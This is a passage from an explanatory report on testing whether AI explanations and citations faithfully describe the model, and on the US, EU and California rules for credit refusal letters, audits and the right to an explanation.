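Delaunay also tested his own variant of KernelSHAP, which fits log-odds instead of probabilities. It did significantly better than ordinary KernelSHAP when he measured how much removing the top words reduced the log-odds, but not when he measured the fall in probability. A method that fits log-odds has an advantage on the first measure. Delaunay reports both results, but a buyer who saw only the first would overrate the method. This is a good reason to have someone other than a method's designer choose the measure.

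The audit also shows why a result of zero false alarms needs a confidence interval. In a test of detecting attempts to manipulate an AI system, the four larger models raised no false alarms on 125 harmless messages. Delaunay gives a 95% interval of 0% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, a service that handles 10,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly block 290 of them. A model can also avoid false alarms but miss many attacks, and three of the four missed between 20% and 30% at the default setting.

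He worked alone, with compressed versions of the models on one consumer graphics card. The emergency notes came from templates, and the samples contained equal numbers of each type of case, unlike the mix in a real emergency department. The audit is a useful example for a reviewer designing tests, but its figures shouldn't be applied to Jev, which he didn't test, or to a bank's credit model.

### Why a pass doesn't carry over

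A pass applies to the system as the reviewer tested it. Even grouping questions differently can change the answers. When Delaunay put two questions about the same text in one request, the smallest model changed its yes-or-no answer in 11.7% of cases. In a smaller sample, the figure was 22.4% when the yes-or-no question came second and 0.9% when it came first. If a hospital asked both questions together to save time, its system would behave differently from one tested with single questions.

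A reviewer also cannot assume that a new version will do at least as well as the old one, even if it is larger. In the same test, a model with 4 billion parameters from the same family changed its answer only 0.1% of the time. In another company's model family, the rate was 9.2% for the smaller model and 16.9% for the larger, although the samples differed.

Changing the document collection can affect the result even if the model stays the same. For example, a hospital might add a second guideline that disagrees with the first, or replace one whose advice the model had memorised.

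The people or questions can change too. Suppose a tool's citations fail 0.5% of the time on common questions and 10% of the time on questions about blood thinners. If 2% of a general clinic's questions concern blood thinners, the overall failure rate is about 0.7%. In a specialist clinic where 30% do, it is about 3.4%. The same tool would meet a 1% limit in the first clinic but not in the second. A bank that starts lending to younger people faces the same problem with its surrogate, because few past applicants resemble the new ones.

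After each change to the system, the reviewer can rerun a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions and have experts read only the answers that differ. This takes little work and is good at finding new faults. But the developer will eventually learn what is in the fixed set, so the reviewer also needs a fresh random sample from time to time.

### What current rules require

For 15 years, US banks followed model-risk guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to the national banks that the OCC supervises. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made.

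The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it covers the model that refused the loan but not a RAG assistant that answers a loan officer's questions. The regulators accept that a bank may never see the code or data behind a model it buys from a vendor, but they still recommend validating the model.

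The guidance treats explanations only as a validation tool. When a validator can't practically assess a model's theory, they can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The regulators don't address whether those measures are accurate. A bank could reasonably go further, because the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. LIME and SHAP arguably fit that definition, in which case they need to be validated themselves.

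The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it lets many developers assess their own systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight points. For points 2 to 8, which include credit assessment, education and employment, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process.

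Point 1 covers biometric systems, such as some uses of facial recognition. Providers can assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise, an outside organisation called a notified body must be involved. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8.

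Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, come closest to regulating explanations. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand those limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. A misleading feature list would undermine both aims, but neither article requires the provider to test whether feature lists are faithful.

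These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those used for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission's page carries a notice that its text predates the amendment. A provider should therefore check the current wording before relying on these rules.

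California has regulated the auditors instead. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), enacted on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The law doesn't itself require any company to have an audit.

Its independence rules bar auditors from assessing their own work or having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, although ordinary payment for the audit is allowed. Staff can't seek a job with the company during the audit, and those who worked on the audited subject for the company in the previous 12 months can't take part. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law does not. Accountants licensed in California can follow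 their own professional standards instead.

The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. A bank reading an audit of a vendor's system could then tell whether the auditor was able to query the model or saw only documents. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

| Rules | Who carries out the review | Must someone test the explanations? |
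| --- | --- | --- |
| US bank guidance | The bank or an outside party, with independence recommended | No |
| EU AI Act, credit models | The provider itself | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards applied | Not expressly |
| California's AB 1405 | A registered auditor who meets the independence rules | No |

The FDA guidance on clinical software has the same gap. A regulator could demand such tests under more general duties, for example by arguing that instructions containing a false account of the output don't help anyone interpret it. Until one does, a hospital or bank that wants the tests will have to ask for them in its contract with the developer.

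### Cost, confidentiality and missing thresholds

Developers can fairly object that these tests are expensive. If two experts spend ten minutes each on 300 citations, they need 100 hours, and the developer may release a new version the next month. Computing time varies widely. Delaunay needed between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds to explain one output of a fast decision model with 512 queries. He puts the time for a model that writes out its answers at 4 to 41 minutes. Explaining 300 cases five times each would take little more than an hour for the fast model and at least 100 hours for the one that writes out its answers.

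Credit models usually run quickly, so computing time is a weak excuse for not testing them. Expert time is a more serious problem, but a developer can spread the cost over all its customers, and the experts can concentrate on claims that would change a patient's treatment. Automatic tests can run on every version, with expert review only after larger changes. A small developer may still struggle to pay, which is a reason for hospitals to share review results instead of each commissioning a review.

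Confidentiality complicates a review because medical records and loan files are private and developers don't want to reveal how their models work. But the tests above require only a way to run the model, not its weights or code, and the reviewer can work on the developer's premises so that the records never leave the site.

Letting a reviewer run a model can still reveal much about how it works. In the study of stroke models described earlier, a language model that could only query them wrote formulas that closely imitated them, and a competitor could do the same with a credit model. Developers can limit this risk by logging the reviewer's queries and forbidding their reuse. The risk doesn't justify refusing access altogether, because a developer that refuses is asking the hospital to accept claims that nobody outside the company has tested.

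The lack of agreed thresholds is harder to answer. Nobody has established how many unfaithful citations are too many, or how large a gap between an explanation's predictions and the model's behaviour is acceptable. Even the choice of measure is disputed. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which leaves much undecided.

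A reviewer can still report failure rates with their confidence limits and let the buyer decide what is acceptable. The buyer should set its threshold before seeing the results, based on how serious a failure would be. A hospital might require that fewer than 1% of citations for doses and test dates lack support, but accept 10% for background information. Other hospitals might choose differently, but each would know what failure rate it had accepted. Some results don't need an agreed threshold. For example, if a bank's software regularly names a feature that the model never receives, the bank should stop sending out its lists.

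## What explanation the affected person is owed

A man who is refused a loan gets a letter from the bank, but he will probably never see a reviewer's report on the bank's model. He may want to learn from the letter why the bank refused him, what he could change before applying again, or whether the bank made a mistake he can challenge. Each of these requires different information, and the law in the United States and the European Union guarantees only some of it.

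### Reasons, remedies and challenges

On the man's list, debt added 9 percentage points to his estimated risk of default and a missed payment added 6. If the list is faithful, it gives him the reasons for the refusal, at least in comparison with the average applicant. It doesn't show how much debt he would have to pay off to be approved. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, he would spot the error and could use it to challenge the refusal. But he can't spot an error in a feature that the list leaves out, and he would need data on other applicants to show that the bank treats similar people differently.

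A list of sources could be much better or much worse than this. Suppose the bank's staff use a RAG assistant to write refusal letters, and the man's letter cites a lending policy that caps debt at 40% of income. If a loan officer refused him under that policy, he can learn the reason from the citation, see what to change and check the bank's arithmetic. But if the refusal came from the scoring model, the policy was not the reason, even if the letter quotes it accurately.

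### The US refusal letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to explain an "adverse action", such as refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a limit. The lender must notify applicants within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them, and it can't just say that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

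The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets these duties in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see its relevance, such as the age of his car. If an application must pass both a scoring model and a human assessment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. The letter citing the debt cap would therefore break the rule if the score caused the refusal.

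A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The letter can say "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The law therefore entitles the applicant to reasons but not to advice on what would change the result. It does not fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

According to the legislative history that the CFPB cites, Congress also wanted the letters to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake by telling them the reasons for the decision. An unfaithful list of reasons would defeat all of these aims.

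### How a lender turns attributions into reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Calculate the difference between the two applicants' scores, in log-odds.
3. Divide this difference among the features using Shapley values, with the approved applicant as the baseline.
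4. Report the features with the largest contributions as the reasons.

If the model is a weighted sum of features, the third step is easy, because each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two applicants' values for it. Shapley values are needed when features interact. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this task when the refused and approved applicants are far apart, because a surrogate fitted near one of them may be badly wrong about the other.

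The lender can choose the reference with which an applicant is compared. Lenders commonly use someone with values near the best possible on every feature, but Nair and colleagues think the median or another percentile is more reasonable. The lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, or the nearest such point the applicant could reach by changing only certain features.

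In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The letter is supposed to explain why the bank refused the man instead of approving him, so it should compare him with someone who only just qualified. A comparison with an ideal customer could list shortcomings that many approved borrowers share.

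Even with a good reference, Shapley values can hide the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a bank that lists only two reasons in its letter would list late payments and credit applications. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the bank had the man's credit use wrong, the letter would give him no reason to check it.

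A letter with four reasons would be enough in this example, but not in a case with a dozen factors. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter.

### A different comparison, a different reason

The official interpretation accepts at least two baselines. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who passed or only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. More exactly, the first group is those "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". Suppose a simple scorecard gives these points, where more is better:

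| Factor | This applicant | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Payment history | 15 | 28 | 27 |

Compared with people near the passing score, the applicant falls 10 points short on debt and 13 on payment history, so payment history is the leading reason. Compared with all applicants, he falls 18 points short on debt and 12 on payment history, so debt is the leading reason. The lender can use either comparison. A letter with several reasons would include both factors, but the same kind of reversal can decide which factor takes the last place on the list.

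In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They compared refused applicants with two groups who had only just passed: a random sample, and the people most similar to the applicant according to the model's decision trees. Switching between the groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%.

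The table shows one applicant from the study, chosen because the change was especially large. The applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards.

| | Random sample | Most similar people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of credit limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a payment 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments (log-odds) | 1.87 | 0.61 |
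| Contribution of revolving credit (log-odds) | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in score (log-odds) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Late payments explain less of the difference when everyone in the comparison group has also paid late. Neither result misdescribes the model, but an applicant who reads "late payments" can do little except wait, while one who reads "revolving credit" might pay down a card.

A lender may not be able to use the second group. The official interpretation allows other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, and results that give a different leading reason in a third of cases are hard to call similar. But the two approved methods can also disagree with each other, so it is unclear how much similarity the CFPB expects. Both approved methods were also written for scorecards with separate points for each factor, which a model built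 from decision trees doesn't have.

### What remains of the CFPB's circular

In June 2022, the CFPB addressed black-box models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03). It said that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so means they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. According to an endnote, explanations from methods like LIME and SHAP approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

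The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a second circular on the sample forms for these letters, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents in total that day. It said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final and that it would continue its review, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. NCLC, a US consumer-law organisation, points out that the withdrawal notice does not dispute the content of any of the documents.

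A final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed Regulation B, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Shanklin and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remain in place.

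The CFPB therefore no longer tells lenders in its guidance to validate their explanations. Lenders must still describe the factors accurately, and a lender that has never tested its lists can't know whether it does. The loss of the effects test probably matters more to some applicants. If a model relies on a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity, an accurate letter would name the postcode, but under the amended regulation the applicant could not base a claim on the unequal effect alone.

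### The European right to an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask any organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

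Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) noted in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the GDPR mentions "an explanation" of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that doesn't bind in the same way as the articles. They expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle the question.

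The EU Court of Justice largely settled what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

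Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she can see. The Court also held that national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

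These GDPR rights depend on the decision being automated, but a bank can't always avoid them by saying that a loan officer makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a human makes a decision about them on the basis of an AI output. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. These uses include credit assessment but not fraud detection.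 EU or national law can restrict the right further, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The warfarin patient would probably have no claim under Article 86. Medical devices are mostly high-risk under a different part of the Act, and a clinical search tool may not be high-risk at all. The loan applicant may have to wait, because the EU has postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2027.

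### Whether an approximation describes what was applied

The Court's "actually applied" and the US interpretation's "actually considered or scored" create the same difficulty for surrogate explanations. The bank applied its model, not the surrogate, to the man. A strict reading would rule out every surrogate explanation, but it would also rule out nearly every explanation he could understand, because any short account of a complicated model leaves something out, and the Court did not want companies to send people the whole formula.

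On a more workable reading, a summary can omit details but can't say anything false about the model, so the bank has to check each statement in its letter. Here are five statements the bank might make about the small loan model described earlier, which gives applicants with both low income and high debt a 90% probability of refusal and everyone else 10%.

| Statement in the letter | Is it true of the model? |
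| --- | --- |
| We considered your income and your debt. | Yes |
| Your income and debt together led to the refusal. | Yes |
| Your low income added 40 percentage points. | Only as a share of the difference from a stated reference applicant |
| With an adequate income, your probability of refusal would have been 50%. | No, it would have been 10% |
| The number of credit cards you hold counted against you. | No, the model never receives it |

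The third statement comes from an exact Shapley calculation, and the fourth from reading the same figure as a prediction. A bank could make the third accurate by naming the reference applicant, though few readers would know how to use that information. It could avoid the error in the fourth by running the model with a higher income instead of relying on the surrogate.

The Court hasn't ruled on surrogates, so a bank can't be sure this reading is right. But it fits the Court's suggestion about different data, which a bank can follow by querying the real model. It also gives the bank little reason to claim trade secrecy, since none of these statements would let a competitor rebuild the model.

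### When the explanation becomes evidence

If the man sues in a US federal court, the bank might offer a printout from its explanation software as evidence of why it refused him. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on enough facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid that test by submitting software output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, except for the output of simple scientific instruments.

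Supporters of the rule argue that nobody can cross-examine a program. Under the rule, a judge would have to ask how often the explanation software is wrong on similar cases, and a bank that had never tested the software would struggle to answer. The Department of Justice objected that Rule 702 already serves this purpose. Another objection is that the rule might encourage parties to do without experts, because it sets out how to get machine evidence admitted without one. Critics also find the term "simple scientific instruments" vague. The most serious problem seems to be that judges would have to assess technical evidence without a witness to explain it.

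The federal courts' rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule was not in force at the end of 2026 and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would first have to approve it, and Congress could still block it. The rule would also apply to the applicant's own evidence, such as an analysis by a program that tests lenders' models for bias.

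### When the bank and the applicant have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues think that methods like LIME and SHAP can't give a refused applicant what the law intends, even if the bank follows every formal step. They first argue that a developer fixing a model wants to know the truth about it, but a bank has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal.

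This description is too simple for banks, which also want to lend to people who will repay and to avoid penalties for inaccurate letters. Bordt and colleagues say that an honest explanation is more likely when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. A loan refusal is often a single exchange, but a bank deals with its regulator for decades, so its incentive to be truthful depends a good deal on whether the regulator checks.

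The next premise, that explanations are useful only if they are true, is hard to dispute. A false explanation can't help the man improve his application, and it may lead him away from the real ground for challenging the decision.

Bordt and colleagues then argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. There are only facts about how its output varies, and different methods summarise these differently, as the comparisons described earlier also showed. The bank can therefore choose a method, its settings and its reference data, and even shape the model itself, to get explanations that suit it, and an outsider who sees only the letter can't tell whether it has done so.

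Some reasons are better than others, even when there is no single true one. A list that names a feature the model never uses is false under any method. Regulators could also remove much of the bank's freedom to choose by fixing the method and the comparison group before any decisions are made. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the threshold, which shows that the purpose of a letter can narrow the choice, but they find no similar answer for how to divide up the effects of features in combination. A bank could still design its model around a fixed method, so someone would need to test the model too.

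Bordt and colleagues also argue that testing can't make the explanations trustworthy. An examiner with limited access to the system can check only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. If the examiner has enough access to check more than that, they could test the decisions directly, which would make the explanations redundant.

This seems right for discrimination. An examiner learns more by comparing how the model treats thousands of applicants than by reading their letters. But such a test might never reveal that one man's file contains another man's missed payment. The applicant whose file it is is most likely to notice such an error, and he needs to know what information the bank used. The argument is therefore stronger against letting the bank choose its own explanation with nobody checking than against explanations in general.

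Bordt and colleagues consider medical diagnosis largely cooperative, because the developer, the doctor and the patient all want the right answer. That can change after an injury. If the warfarin patient bleeds and sues, the citations that helped the doctor become part of her defence, and the developer has a reason to claim that the tool relied on the best guideline.

### Telling the applicant what would have changed the result

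Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that counterfactual explanations could help people understand, contest and alter decisions without the company having to disclose its model. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant, "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher".

Counterfactuals have an advantage over Shapley values. They would distinguish the two banks described earlier, whose lists look identical although the applicant has to correct one problem at the first and both at the second. An examiner can also check a counterfactual with a single query, because it is a claim about the model.

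The bank can still choose which explanation to give. Suppose it lends only to people with an estimated default risk below 15%, and the man's 21% would have fallen to 14% with any one of three changes: €6,000 less debt, €9,000 more income or no missed payment. All three explanations are true, but if the bank mentions only income, he may spend a year looking for a better job when he could have paid off a loan, and he won't learn that the missed payment counted.

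A bank can't settle which change to describe to a rejected loan applicant just by choosing the smallest, because someone has to decide how much debt is equivalent to how much income. Nair and colleagues add that people can change some features more easily than others, and that the approval boundary is an estimate from data. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time he applies again, so making the change doesn't guarantee that he will get the loan.

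A counterfactual also does not show that the refusal was fair. The man might well have been approved with €6,000 less debt, but an applicant from another ethnic group might have been approved with as much debt as the man has now.

The bank could partly make up for this by printing the values it used for his debt, income and payment history next to its reasons. He could then catch the wrongly recorded missed payment even if the explanation method had ranked it last.
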